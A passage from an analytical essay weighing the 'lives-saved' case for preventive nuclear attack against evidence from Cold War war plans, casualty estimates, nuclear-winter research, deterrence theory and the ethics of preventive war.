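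According to *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (Burr 2001), General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, gave the president a summary of Kaysen's memorandum on 19 September. Kennedy then asked the military whether a limited first strike was feasible, and whether attacks could leave out cities, China or Eastern Europe. The next day he met General Thomas Power, who by then ran Strategic Air Command. Power said that if general atomic war was inevitable, the United States should strike first once it had located the main Soviet nuclear targets. He also doubted the latest intelligence estimate, which gave the Soviet Union only about twenty launch pads for long-range missiles. Lemnitzer and Taylor disagreed with him.

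Power, who would have carried out the attack, believed there were Soviet missiles that nobody had found. He may have been wrong, but an attacker would have had to stake millions of lives on which general was right.

Lemnitzer defended the existing plan and let Kaysen's idea drop. Khrushchev withdrew his deadline over Berlin in October. In a 1986 interview, Kaysen answered his critics by saying that he and his colleagues had never urged anyone to implement the strike, according to Digital Commonwealth's summary, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen, 1986* (1986).

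The next year the Air Force proposed building a force large enough for a first strike. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy that in a war in 1968 even this force would leave about 100 Soviet missiles intact, which could kill some 50 million Americans. He did not consider that acceptable, and Kennedy let his decision stand.

### Ellsberg's 600 million

The best-known estimate of how many people the full American plan would have killed comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who was advising the Pentagon on nuclear planning in 1961. That spring he drafted a question that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs in Kennedy's name, asking how many people the plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China. The Chiefs replied within a week with a graph showing 275 million deaths in the first hours, rising to 325 million after six months.

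He then asked about deaths elsewhere. The Joint Chiefs added about 100 million in Eastern Europe, possibly 100 million in Western Europe, depending on where the wind carried the fallout, and at least another 100 million in countries near the Soviet Union and China, including Finland, India and Japan. The total was roughly 600 million, excluding deaths from Soviet retaliation and from fire. Ellsberg thinks that counting the fire deaths would have brought the total to a billion or more.

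Nobody has found the documents Ellsberg saw. Burr reports that an archived estimate from 1961 gives 212 million dead, including the Chinese, though many Pentagon records from those years remain unprocessed. Some of the gap between this figure and Ellsberg's exists because the archived casualty tables cover the first three days, while his graph covered six months and his second answer included countries that the plan did not target.

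The estimates for Eastern Europe are harder to reconcile. Kaysen's tables put deaths there at about 4 million, or 4% of the population, while Ellsberg's figure implies that nearly all of the region's roughly 100 million people would have died. The Joint Chiefs may have counted months of fallout and weapons outside the main plan, or Ellsberg, writing nearly fifty years later, may have misremembered the breakdown. His total is the recollection of one well-placed witness, so 212 million is the safer figure.

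The safer figure is probably too low, however. The National Security Archive's *Long-Classified U.S. Estimates of Nuclear War Casualties During the Cold War* (2022) found that official studies regularly underestimated deaths. Analysts in a 1969 study counted only blast deaths and admitted that the real number would be higher.

If N is 212 million and the later war would kill about 250 million, a perfect attack saves lives on balance only if the chance of that war is above about 85%. If N is 600 million, the attack cannot save lives on balance unless the later war would kill more than 600 million. Most of the people who would have died in the later war were Soviet and Chinese, and the attack would have killed them first. It could have saved only people on the attacker's side and anyone else the later war would have killed but the attack would not.

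### Keeping the threat away

Even an attack that worked perfectly would destroy only the weapons that existed at the time. The Soviet Union had built its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, despite the devastation of the Second World War. An attack could have killed many of the scientists and wrecked the plants, but knowledge of how to make a bomb was already spreading, and Harmon's committee did not expect the damage to Soviet industry to be permanent.

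So the attacker has to keep the enemy from rebuilding indefinitely. Suppose that inspections, backed by the threat of further attacks, have a 98% chance of stopping a defeated enemy from rearming in any one year. The chance of success over fifty years is then about 36%. At 99% a year, it is about 61%. These are upper limits on s, because they assume that the first attack went perfectly.

The attacker could instead bomb the country again each time it recovered. Suppose recovery takes ten years and each attack kills 10 million people. Five attacks over fifty years would then kill 50 million. That is more than the expected deaths from never attacking in the earlier example, which were about 39 million, assuming a 1% yearly risk of a war that would kill 100 million.

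Other countries could also build a bomb. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. If the danger was nuclear war in general, the United States would have had to inspect all of them, including its allies, and attack any that refused. The world authority that Russell and von Neumann hoped for would have needed the power to fight, so their plan would have replaced the risk of one large war with an indefinite risk of smaller wars of enforcement.

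The best evidence that a defeated enemy can stay disarmed comes from Germany and Japan. Neither has built nuclear weapons since 1945, although both could have. But the Allies achieved that by occupying both countries after a war that killed tens of millions, and afterwards the United States promised to protect them. An attacker who relied on this precedent would have had to occupy the Soviet Union and add the deaths from conquering it to N.

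### Osirak and Iran

No state has attacked another's nuclear programme with nuclear weapons, but several have done it with ordinary bombs.

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. But Saddam Hussein responded by starting a much larger programme in secret. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000. Hamza's claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war proved unreliable, so his exact figures may be wrong, but United Nations inspectors did find a large hidden programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option before the raid, and that the raid led it to commit firmly.

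Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israeli air force commander who had planned the raid, saying it had made his job easier. Nobody can know how far Iraq would have got with the reactor intact. Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the years of intrusive inspections that followed ended the programme. Fear of it persisted, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, largely to remove weapons programmes that no longer existed.

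Iran is a more recent test. Israel attacked its nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June, dropping its heaviest conventional bombs on buried enrichment plants. The strikes and the twelve-day war around them killed about a thousand people in Iran. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked within days, estimated that the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear work by a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years.

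Before the attack, international inspectors had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. The attack damaged the programme, but it also led Iran to suspend its cooperation with the inspectors, who could then no longer verify where the material was. On 28 February 2026, eight months after the attack, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. The nuclear programme was not the only reason, but they would have had less reason to attack again if they had believed the first attack had removed the danger.

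These cases show that even an attack that hits its targets may only delay a nuclear programme. An advocate of nuclear attack could reply that the raids were too small, and that a country that has lost its cities cannot build a secret programme of 7,000 people. That is probably true for some years. But the raids were tolerable because they killed only eleven people in one case and about a thousand in the other. Destroying the country would raise s, but it would also raise N to many millions.

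### How smoke could starve people far away

None of the official estimates from the 1940s to the 1960s included the effect on the climate, because scientists did not work it out until the 1980s. It could happen in five steps:

1. Nuclear explosions over cities start fires across a wide area, and buildings, fuel and plastics burn.
2. The fires produce soot. If they merge into a firestorm, the rising hot air carries it to the height at which airliners fly, or above.
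3. Sunlight warms the dark soot, which heats the air around it and makes it rise further, into the stratosphere. There is no rain at that height to wash it out, so it spreads around the world and stays for years.
4. The soot blocks sunlight. The surface cools, rainfall decreases and growing seasons shorten.
5. Harvests fail in many countries at once, governments stop exporting food, and people starve.

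In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues quantified the last two steps in *Nature Food*. They ran climate and crop models for several amounts of soot, and estimated how many people would have no food at the end of the second year if countries stopped trading and distributed their own food as efficiently as possible. The figure of five billion deaths that often appears in the press comes from this study.

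| Weapons used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Deaths from the explosions | Deaths from famine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The smallest of these wars has a total explosive power of 1.5 megatons, and the American stockpile of 1948 had 1.25. The "small" war that Russell had in mind is therefore near the bottom of the range in which Xia and colleagues predict mass famine. Any famine would have killed fewer people than their table suggests, because there were fewer bombs and the world had under a third of today's population. But if famine after an attack on seventy Soviet cities had killed even a tenth as many people as they predict for the smallest war, it would have killed nearly ten times as many as the Harmon committee expected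 the bombs to kill.

Robock and the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon argued in *Self-Assured Destruction* (2012) that if a state with a large arsenal burned its enemy's cities in a first strike, the smoke would also ruin the attacker's own harvests. The attack would therefore be suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. This argument depends on cities burning, and a strike like Kaysen's, limited to remote bases, would produce much less smoke.

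### The doubts about nuclear winter

Other modellers think most of the smoke would stay low and be washed out by rain. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the same war of 100 small bombs in more detail, starting with the fires. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, they got about the same cooling as the earlier studies. But their simulated fires produced only about 3.7 million tonnes, and the great majority of it never rose above the weather, so the effect on the climate was much smaller.

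Robock and his colleagues replied that Reisner's team had modelled a district with too little to burn and had stopped the simulation too soon. A group at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, led by Benjamin Wagman, found in 2020 that the answer depends largely on how much fuel each part of a city contains. So the dispute is mainly about the second step in the list above, and no experiment can settle it. The burning of dozens of Japanese cities in 1945, the nearest real case, produced no cooling that researchers can clearly distinguish from natural variation. But those fires probably put far less than 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper air, so they cannot rule out the larger effect.

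In 2021, Congress ordered an independent review of the environmental effects of nuclear war (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*), which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee found major uncertainties at every stage, which accumulate from one stage to the next. They are especially large for the fires and the smoke they produce, and for how people and economies would respond. The committee left out radioactive fallout and did not estimate a number of deaths (the latter noted in a blog summary, energyskeptic's *Environmental effects of nuclear winter*). It recommended that agencies compare the competing models systematically. It also advised researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases and more to the range of possible outcomes (Exchange Monitor, *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*).

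An attacker cannot treat that uncertainty as a reason to leave the famine out of N. If a government thinks there is only a one in five chance that Xia and colleagues are right about a war of 100 small bombs, the famine still adds about 51 million expected deaths, nearly twice the number the explosions would kill. If Reisner's team is certainly right, the famine adds almost none. Most honest estimates will fall somewhere between, and a government would have to choose one without being able to test it.

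The famine also raises L, the death toll of the later war, which can strengthen the case for attack. If an early attack would kill 280 million people, famine included, and the later war would kill 5.7 billion, N is about 5% of L. On those figures a reliable attack would be worth making even if the later war were quite unlikely. But if the attacker needs thousands of weapons to disarm its enemy and many of them fall on or near cities, N approaches L and the advantage disappears. Nuclear winter therefore rules out the large attacks that American planners prepared in 1961. A small attack that burns few cities could still be justified, provided that it disarms the enemy at the first attempt, because a failure could bring on the war that would starve most of the world.

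## Deterrence as the missing alternative

Russell and von Neumann compared a war now with a war later. They gave little thought to the possibility that both sides would arm heavily, threaten each other for decades and never fight, which is roughly what happened. Premise 4 is that no other option would lead to fewer expected deaths than an attack now. It is false if deterrence could have made the later war unlikely enough.

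The break-even formula already allows for peace, since the probability of a later war can be well below 100%. But it treats that probability as something a state can estimate but not change. Take the invented attack used earlier, which kills 10 million people, has an 80% chance of working, and starts a war that kills another 100 million if it fails. The expected deaths from attacking are 30 million. The expected deaths from waiting fifty years are about 39 million if the yearly risk of war is 1%, but about 18 million if the state uses those years to build forces that cut the yearly risk to 0.4%.

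But deterrence usually works by making war more terrible. If the same forces doubled the death toll of a war, the expected deaths from waiting would be about 36 million, and attacking would again be better. So the case for deterrence depends on whether it lowers the chance of war by a larger factor than it raises the death toll.

### What Russell left out

Lackey calls Russell's choice between a one-sided nuclear war and Soviet domination of the world a false dilemma. His criticism that Russell ignored mutual deterrence is about a later book, *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, which Russell published in 1959 while campaigning against nuclear weapons. Lackey considers this the book's greatest weakness. By then the United States was building the submarines that would do most to make deterrence stable.

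In the same book, Russell compared "brinkmanship", which he associated with Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, to the game of Chicken. Lackey admires this idea more than any other of Russell's, and could find no earlier use of the comparison in the main works on nuclear strategy. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other along the white line of a road, and the first to swerve loses face. Each driver would most like to hold firm while the other swerves. The next best outcome is for both to swerve, then to swerve alone, and the worst is for both to hold firm.

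Russell hoped that statesmen who understood the game of Chicken would stop playing it. Lackey points out that players gain nothing from this kind of good sense, because a driver who knows that the other is sensible enough to swerve does best by holding firm. Russell's own ultimatum of the 1940s relied on the same logic, since he expected Stalin to swerve if the West held firm.

Russell did consider deterrence. In 1945 he suggested that America could protect its allies with its monopoly on the bomb, and in 1948 he wanted Western Europe to be strong enough to discourage a Soviet attack. But he doubted that peace could last once both sides had the bomb. He told the House of Lords in 1945 that the world had to choose between mutual destruction and the abolition of war.

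Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, distrusted choices of this kind. In 1963 he described both "Destroy the Russians or they'll destroy us" and "Disarm or face world annihilation" as "counsels of desperation, fear of the dark" (quoted in Zarate and Sokolski, *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009). By then he had spent years working out what a third option, deterrence, would require.

### Surviving the first blow

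When both sides have second-strike capability, a government that strikes first will lose its cities, just as it would if the enemy struck first. Neither government gains by attacking, and each knows this about the other, so neither has a reason to rush to attack. The two governments need not trust each other, as long as each can see that the other could retaliate and both want to keep their cities.

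Many people in the 1950s assumed that two sides would deter each other as soon as both had nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter (1958) disputed this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that a Soviet attack would be folly even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never leave the ground. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate bases in very strong shelters, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack directed at it.

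He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

1. It must operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without serious accidents.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Somebody must decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. The weapons must have the range to reach enemy territory.
5. They must get past the enemy's fighters and missiles.
6. They must destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation.

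If each weapon had a hypothetical 80% chance of clearing each of the last five hurdles, only about a third would clear all five. The enemy can also plan its attack and its defences around whichever hurdle is hardest for the force it faces. Submarines, for example, were good at surviving an attack, but in 1958 it was hard to be sure an order would reach them.

Wohlstetter thought that if each side could disarm the other by striking first, they would be like gunfighters in a Western, and delay would be extraordinarily risky for both. He thought sane leaders might start such a war. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well. Its leaders might accept smaller losses to avoid something they feared more, such as a revolt spreading from Eastern Europe or an American attack.

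Wohlstetter seems to have overestimated how soon the Soviet Union could make such an attack, since American intelligence estimated that it had only about twenty long-range missile launch pads in 1961. But his main point, that both sides can have enormous arsenals and still have good reason to strike first, does not depend on the timing.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Thomas Schelling gave the best-known analysis of this danger in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which he included in *Strategy of Conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. He begins with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But either might shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

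Schelling used abstract units, but the model is easier to follow with invented death tolls. The table gives deaths on your own side, in millions.

| | Enemy waits | Enemy strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **You wait** | 0 | 50 |
| **You strike** | 20 | 40 |

If you strike an enemy that was waiting, you still lose 20 million people because some of its weapons survive. If both sides strike, you lose 40 million instead of 50 million because your attack destroys some of the weapons that would otherwise have hit you.

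If both sides wait, neither does better by striking, because it would lose 20 million people instead of none. If both strike, neither does better by waiting, because it would lose 50 million instead of 40 million. Both sides would much prefer that both wait, but neither can bring that about alone.

Let x be the probability that the enemy will strike. Waiting leads to 50x million expected deaths, and striking first leads to 20(1 − x) + 40x million, or 20 + 20x million. Striking first leads to fewer expected deaths only if 50x is greater than 20 + 20x, which requires x to be greater than two thirds.

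Schelling reaches the same answer by comparing two mistakes. Striking an enemy that would have waited causes 20 million deaths. Waiting when the enemy is going to strike causes 10 million more deaths than striking first would have. Striking is therefore justified only if the odds of an enemy attack are better than 20 to 10, or two to one. Ellsberg calls this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*.

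The threshold depends heavily on how many enemy weapons a first strike can destroy:

| Effect of your first strike | Your deaths if you strike first | Your deaths if both strike | You should strike if the chance of an enemy strike is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys most enemy weapons | 5 million | 40 million | One third |
| Destroys some enemy weapons | 20 million | 40 million | Two thirds |
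| Destroys too few to matter | 50 million | 50 million | No threshold: striking is never better |

In all three cases, a country loses 50 million people if only its enemy strikes. In the last case, both sides have secure second-strike capability, so even a government that was certain of an imminent attack would save none of its own people by striking first.

All these figures leave out the enemy's dead, which the lives-saved argument has to include. If the enemy's losses mirror yours, then in the first table a war that one side starts kills 70 million people in all, and a war in which both strike kills 80 million. Someone who counts everyone equally should therefore wait, whatever the enemy does, because striking before the enemy only changes which country loses 50 million people and which loses 20 million. The fear in Schelling's model affects governments that care more about their own citizens,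 as nearly all do.

### Being known to accept the argument

Advocates of preventive attack have a different reason to strike. They expect a much worse war later, and an enemy that knows this has to consider whether they will attack.

Schelling asked whether a small chance of attack could grow into a large one as each side worried about the other's worries. He gave each side a basic probability of attacking when it should not, because of madness, an accident, or a real preference for war that the other side had not recognised. He assumed that both sides knew these probabilities and calculated perfectly. In his main example, a side had reason to strike once the other's probability of attacking passed one half. When each side's basic probability was 20%, neither had any reason to strike. When one side's was 80% and the other's 20%, the safer side had to strike first in self-defence, and the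 more dangerous side, knowing this, would strike too.

He had expected a gradual spiral but did not find one. Perfectly calculating rivals either wait or strike, and fears below the threshold for striking do no harm. Talk of preventive war therefore does not always make an enemy attack. But a government that accepts the lives-saved argument might really prefer to attack, so accepting it raises the basic probability that the government will do so. An enemy that puts the chance of attack at 40% should wait if its threshold is two thirds and strike if its threshold is one third.

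The enemy's fear can also strengthen the case for attack. Suppose a state considers an attack justified only if the chance of a later war is at least 30%, and it estimates the chance at 20%. Its officials discuss the calculation in public, the frightened enemy puts its forces on alert, and the state raises its estimate to 35%. The attack now meets the state's standard, although neither side wanted a war and the estimate rose only because the enemy came to fear the state.

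Real governments are also less steady than Schelling's perfect calculators. He found that fears do compound when people are simply nervous, since a householder who sees the burglar's hand shaking becomes more likely to shoot. They can also compound through warning systems. A radar operator ordered to miss fewer attacking aircraft will generally mistake more seagulls for aircraft. A side that expects an attack will accept more of these false alarms. This makes it more dangerous to the other side, which may then accept more false alarms too. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov judged that his alarm was false, which would have been harder for an officer who thought that the enemy was looking for the right moment to attack.

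Schelling quotes a 1957 speech in which General Groves said that America's reluctance to strike first was a military disadvantage but also helped prevent a world war, because the Kremlin would be much less likely to attack if it knew of that reluctance.

An advocate could reply that a government should accept the argument in secret. Secrecy would be hard to keep in a democracy. In 1950, a US navy secretary and an Air Force general both spoke publicly about starting a war. Secrecy would also leave the enemy unsure whether an attack was planned, and Schelling thought it very important for a state that plans no surprise attack to let its enemy see that for itself.

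The reply that the Soviet Union could not have struck first is better, at least for the years before 1949, when it had no bombs. American talk of preventive war could not have provoked a nuclear attack in those years, but it could still have led the Soviet government to hurry its bomb programme, hide its factories or move its armies west.

This is also why an ultimatum like Russell's was risky once both sides had the bomb. A reputation for recklessness helps in Chicken because the other driver swerves, but in Schelling's model a reputation for being ready to attack gives the other side a reason to attack first. Whoever issues the ultimatum has to guess which game the enemy thinks it is playing.

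### Protecting the other side's weapons

Schelling argued that peace depends on neither side being able to destroy the other's ability to strike back, even if one arsenal is much larger. A state should therefore want its enemy's retaliatory forces to be safe as well as its own. He compared the two sides to business partners who do not trust each other and keep two padlocks on their vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

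Schelling therefore thought Americans should hope that Soviet missile submarines proved impossible to find. He accepted that the navy had to keep looking, since the Soviet Union might discover a way to detect submarines first. Deterrence holds each side's cities hostage, which is a moral problem of its own.

Large arsenals may also be safer than small ones. Schelling supposed that a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and that each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. To bring the survivors below 100, the enemy needs a little over 200 missiles if the state has 200, more than 800 if it has 400, and more than 2,400 if it has 800. Cheating on an arms treaty would therefore help an attacker far more when both sides have few missiles. Schelling called this a greatly simplified picture and did not think it a strong argument for an arms race.

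Some weapons increase the danger of a first strike. In the late 1950s the United States agreed to put Thor and Jupiter missiles at unprotected bases in Europe. Wohlstetter thought the missiles probably could not survive a Soviet attack but would be well placed to attack the Soviet Union. Ellsberg worked out that a Soviet surprise attack would be hardly less effective than before, but that suffering a first strike would become worse for the Soviet Union and making one would become more attractive for the United States. Both sides would then need less evidence of an enemy attack to justify striking. Kennedy quietly agreed to remove the Jupiters in Turkey at the end of the Cuban missile crisis.

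Making forces harder to destroy can also make accidents more likely, because it often means keeping more weapons ready, dispersed or in the air. Wohlstetter took this risk seriously and supported the Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers launched on a warning turned back unless they received a further order to attack. A bomber with a broken radio would therefore turn back, even if war had begun, and could not start a war by mistake.

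### Whether deterrence was an option in 1946

None of these protected forces existed when Russell gave his speeches or when von Neumann made his remark. Lackey dates mutual second-strike capability to the late 1960s. The deterrence objection is therefore weaker against someone writing in 1946 than in 1966.

An advocate in 1946 could also have argued that mutual deterrence would come only after a very dangerous period in which both sides had bombs but neither could protect them. That fear was reasonable, since Wohlstetter still had it in 1958. Suppose a forecaster in 1946 had put the risk of war at 2% a year for fifteen years of vulnerable bombers and 0.2% a year for the next thirty-five. The total risk over the fifty years is about 31%, just above the break-even probability for the attack with an 80% chance of working. In 1966, with the dangerous years over, the same forecaster would have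 put the risk for the next fifty years at about 10%.

Deterrence was already conceivable in 1946, when Bernard Brodie argued that the chief purpose of armed forces must change from winning wars to averting them. The United States also had a strong one-sided deterrent as long as it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

The lives-saved argument also depends on the attack working, but the American bomber force was weakest in the years when deterrence was least developed. An advocate would have to identify a time when an attack would have worked and stable deterrence was still too uncertain to rely on. The evidence from American war planning does not show that there was one.

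The case for deterrence rests partly on the incentives that secure forces create, which anyone could have worked out before knowing how the Cold War would end. The absence of a war cannot settle whether deterrence kept the peace, and a commenter defending von Neumann in an online discussion, *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, attributes the peace to luck.

### If deterrence must fail eventually

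A more troubling reply is that deterrence only postpones the war. Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, accepts for the sake of argument that nuclear weapons make war very unlikely, and even that it is permissible to threaten enemy civilians, but he still thinks keeping the weapons is wrong. He argues that unless the risk steadily falls, war becomes almost certain eventually, and he compares deterrence to playing Russian roulette every day for decades. At 1% a year, which he considers a reasonable guess for the Cold War, the chance of war passes 50% after 69 years.

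Deterrence protects the generations before a nuclear war and leaves the harm to those after it. Rendall likens this to running up budget deficits, and argues that it is unjust under three theories of what people owe their descendants, including utilitarianism.

Rendall's argument counts against any policy that leaves a constant risk of nuclear war, and a constant risk would remain after a preventive attack. Advocates of attack might welcome the argument because it implies that a later war is almost certain. But if they look centuries ahead to reach that conclusion, their attack must also prevent nuclear war for centuries, which would take permanent control over every country that might rearm.

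Rendall proposes that Russia and the United States cut their arsenals to about 200 warheads each. Complete disarmament would be ideal, but he thinks a state at war could not be trusted not to rearm, so a failed attempt might be worse than none. He would prefer small arsenals even if they made war somewhat more likely, because he would rather have a limited war sooner than an unlimited one later. This is very close to what Russell said at Westminster School, but Rendall's policy kills nobody at the outset and may never kill anyone, while a preventive attack kills millions of people on the first day.

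Smaller arsenals have problems, though. By Schelling's arithmetic, 200 missiles are much easier to destroy in a surprise attack than 800, so the remaining weapons would have to be extremely well hidden. And a war with 400 warheads might not be limited. Used mostly on cities, they could starve well over a billion people if Xia and colleagues are right about nuclear winter.

The claim that war must come also assumes that the annual risk won't keep falling. If the risk starts at 1% a year and falls each year by 3% of its value, to 0.97% in the second year and about 0.94% in the third, the total chance of war never exceeds about 28%. Rendall allows for this, but he expects nuclear rivalries and arms races to return, and the lapse of arms control treaties since he wrote supports him. A state that relies on deterrence therefore has to keep reducing the risk. That is demanding, but it can start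 with better warning systems, safer weapons and treaties.

### "Missiles and Morals"

Expected deaths can also count against deterrence and in favour of disarmament. In "Missiles and Morals" (1982), which he summarises in *Immoral Risks* (1985), Lackey compared the most likely nuclear war under deterrence, a two-sided war, with the most likely one if the United States unilaterally gave up its nuclear weapons, a one-sided attack on America. He argued that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people.

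Suppose a one-sided attack on a disarmed America would kill 10 million people and a two-sided war would kill 150 million. If lives are what matters, deterrence is better than disarmament only if it makes nuclear war more than fifteen times less likely. For example, if a disarmed America would face a 15% chance of attack, deterrence would have to keep the chance of war below 1% over the same period. Lackey did not believe that deterrence reduced the risk that much, and he concluded that utilitarians should condemn it.

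The argument depends heavily on the factor of fifteen, and the two probabilities are guesses. Japan, the only country to suffer a nuclear attack, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, although it was already at war. Lackey also compares only nuclear wars, which leaves out any large conventional war that nuclear weapons have prevented. Another war on the scale of the Second World War would kill tens of millions of people, so even a modest reduction in its probability would be very valuable.

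Lackey draws on a 1915 essay by Russell to answer the fear that a disarmed West would be open to conquest or blackmail. Russell considered what would happen if England disbanded its army and navy and resisted an occupier passively, and argued that Germany would have no pretext for invading and could gain little by it. Lackey suggests that a country with ordinary armed forces and no nuclear weapons might also be too costly to occupy. He admits that this argument relies on a rational enemy, but deterrence does too.

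Whatever the merits of its policy, the article raises a problem for anyone who wants to attack first to save lives. A preventive attack makes a one-sided nuclear war certain, while disarming only makes one possible. Suppose that either one-sided war would kill 10 million people. Attacking would then cause at least 10 million expected deaths, and 30 million if the attack has a one in five chance of failing and starting the larger war. Disarming would cause 5 million expected deaths if the chance of an enemy attack is one half, and no more than 10 million even if the enemy is certain to attack.

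An advocate of attack who counts only deaths would therefore have to explain why the United States should not have given up its bombs in 1948. He might say that the Soviet Union would have killed far more people in a one-sided war, or under its rule afterwards, than America would have killed by attacking. He might say that other countries would have built bombs and fought each other. He would need evidence for these factual claims. If he says instead that American deaths matter more, he may be saying what most governments believe, but he is no longer making the lives-saved argument.

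## If every state were allowed to reason this way

The lives-saved argument isn't specific to the United States. Any state that expects a rival to attack it eventually can reason the same way, and so can the rival. Even if an attack looks best when one government considers it alone, the results might be disastrous if every government followed the same reasoning.

### Luban's defence of the rule

The best-known version of this objection is in the philosopher David Luban's *Preventive War* (2004). Luban takes the case for preventive war to rest on the claims that a state's security is worth protecting and that fighting now is better than fighting later. Michael Walzer had already argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that even if both claims are sometimes true, states would do better not to act on them, because doing so would lead to a great many fruitless wars.

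Walzer put little weight on his own reply because he doubted that anyone could do the calculation, which would require experiments with wars fought and wars avoided. Luban thinks Walzer gave up too easily, since we can see without elaborate calculation that the states that treated aggression as ordinary policy killed tens of millions of people in the twentieth century.

One objection is that states ignore such rules anyway. The political scientist Richard Betts wrote in *A History of Thankfully Lost Opportunities* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, 2003) that he knew of no case in which international law had stopped a government from going to war. Luban answers that states break all moral rules about war so often that nobody can prove any of them has saved lives. He would judge a rule by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. If every state always obeyed, the best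 rule would probably be pacifism, since nobody would ever need to defend themselves.

Luban then imagines replacing the present rule, which allows force only against an actual or imminent attack, with one that would let any state go to war whenever striking early would be better for it than waiting until the enemy's attack was imminent. This rule would be too broad, because it would have justified a first strike by either superpower during the Cold War if either had seen a good opportunity. Henry Kissinger, who did not generally oppose the use of force, warned in 2002 that India and Pakistan would each gain a right to attack the other.

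The extra wars would also depend on judgments that people make badly. Reasonable people disagree about distant threats, and their judgment gets worse when the stakes are high. Nobody would find out afterwards whether a particular war had been necessary, since even the enemy's leaders may not know what they will want in a few years. Permitting preventive attacks would also create some of the threats it was meant to remove, because rivals would have to fear such attacks from each other.

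Luban adds that governments could abuse the permission by exaggerating threats, as he thinks the Bush administration did over Iraq. But he gives this objection less weight because his others apply even to governments that act in good faith.

An advocate of preventive war can argue that a world with more wars might have fewer deaths if each early war replaces a larger one. Luban replies that states have mostly gone to war when they thought it would benefit them, much as they would under a general permission, and that the result was the devastation of Europe. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive. Great powers have fought each other much less since the United Nations Charter restricted war in 1945, but nuclear weapons arrived in the same year, so it is very hard to separate the two effects.

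### The exception for rogue states

Luban doesn't reject every preventive war. Many people conclude from the 1930s that Britain and France fought too late. He thinks this lesson depends on the kind of government Hitler led. Hitler had praised violence and conquest for years and was rearming to practise them.

He therefore allows a preventive war against a "rogue state", which he identifies by four features: militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing ability to threaten others. He argues that an attack by such a state counts as imminent because it is very likely, even if it is not close in time. He gives 80% as an example of how likely it would have to be.

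Only the state that the rogue threatens may act. Luban thought Iraq's weapons, if it had them, would have threatened Iran or perhaps Israel, so the exception gave the United States no right to invade. A state also may not attack to protect its prosperity. Otherwise Japan, which feared that the American navy could cut off its imports, would have been justified in attacking Pearl Harbor.

Luban's most important restriction for the lives-saved argument is that small yearly risks do not add up to an imminent attack. A 10% chance of attack each year adds up to 80% in a little over fifteen years, but an enemy with a 10% chance of attacking in a given year probably does not intend to attack, and the total mostly reflects the chance that something will change. At 2% a year, the total would reach 80% after about eighty years, so if such totals counted, nearly any lasting rivalry would eventually qualify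 as an imminent threat.

An act consequentialist will find this odd, since deaths count equally even if the enemy attacks only because it changed its mind. Luban's restriction makes sense only as part of a rule for many states. An attack that his rule forbids can still reduce expected deaths, so an advocate of the attack has to explain why breaking the rule is justified.

### Whether the exception could cover a nuclear attack

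In 1948, Stalin's Soviet Union had most of the features of a rogue state. It had invaded Poland and Finland, annexed the Baltic states, and was working on an atomic bomb. But there was little evidence that it meant to attack the United States, and Luban's exception requires evidence of intentions. Western Europe was in more danger, but no country there had atomic bombs yet. An American attack to protect Europe would have been a third party's war, which Luban does not allow.

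Another problem is who decides which states are rogues. Byrne (2011), reviewing a book of essays on preventive war, reports that Luban himself later suggested that the United States could reasonably be suspected of "veering toward rogue status". A government in Tehran or Pyongyang would probably agree, and if it were right, a rule that permitted nuclear attacks on rogue states would permit one on the United States.

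In *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* (2005), the philosopher Henry Shue accepts an exception only for enemies who would attack whatever one did, because threatening them gives them no new reason to attack. But he thinks anyone making such a threat must name its targets precisely. Ambiguity can help deterrence, because an adversary unsure what would provoke a response may be more cautious, but with preventive attack it frightens governments that had no plans to attack and gives them a reason to strike first. Shue knew of no government at the time that was unconditionally committed to attacking the United States.

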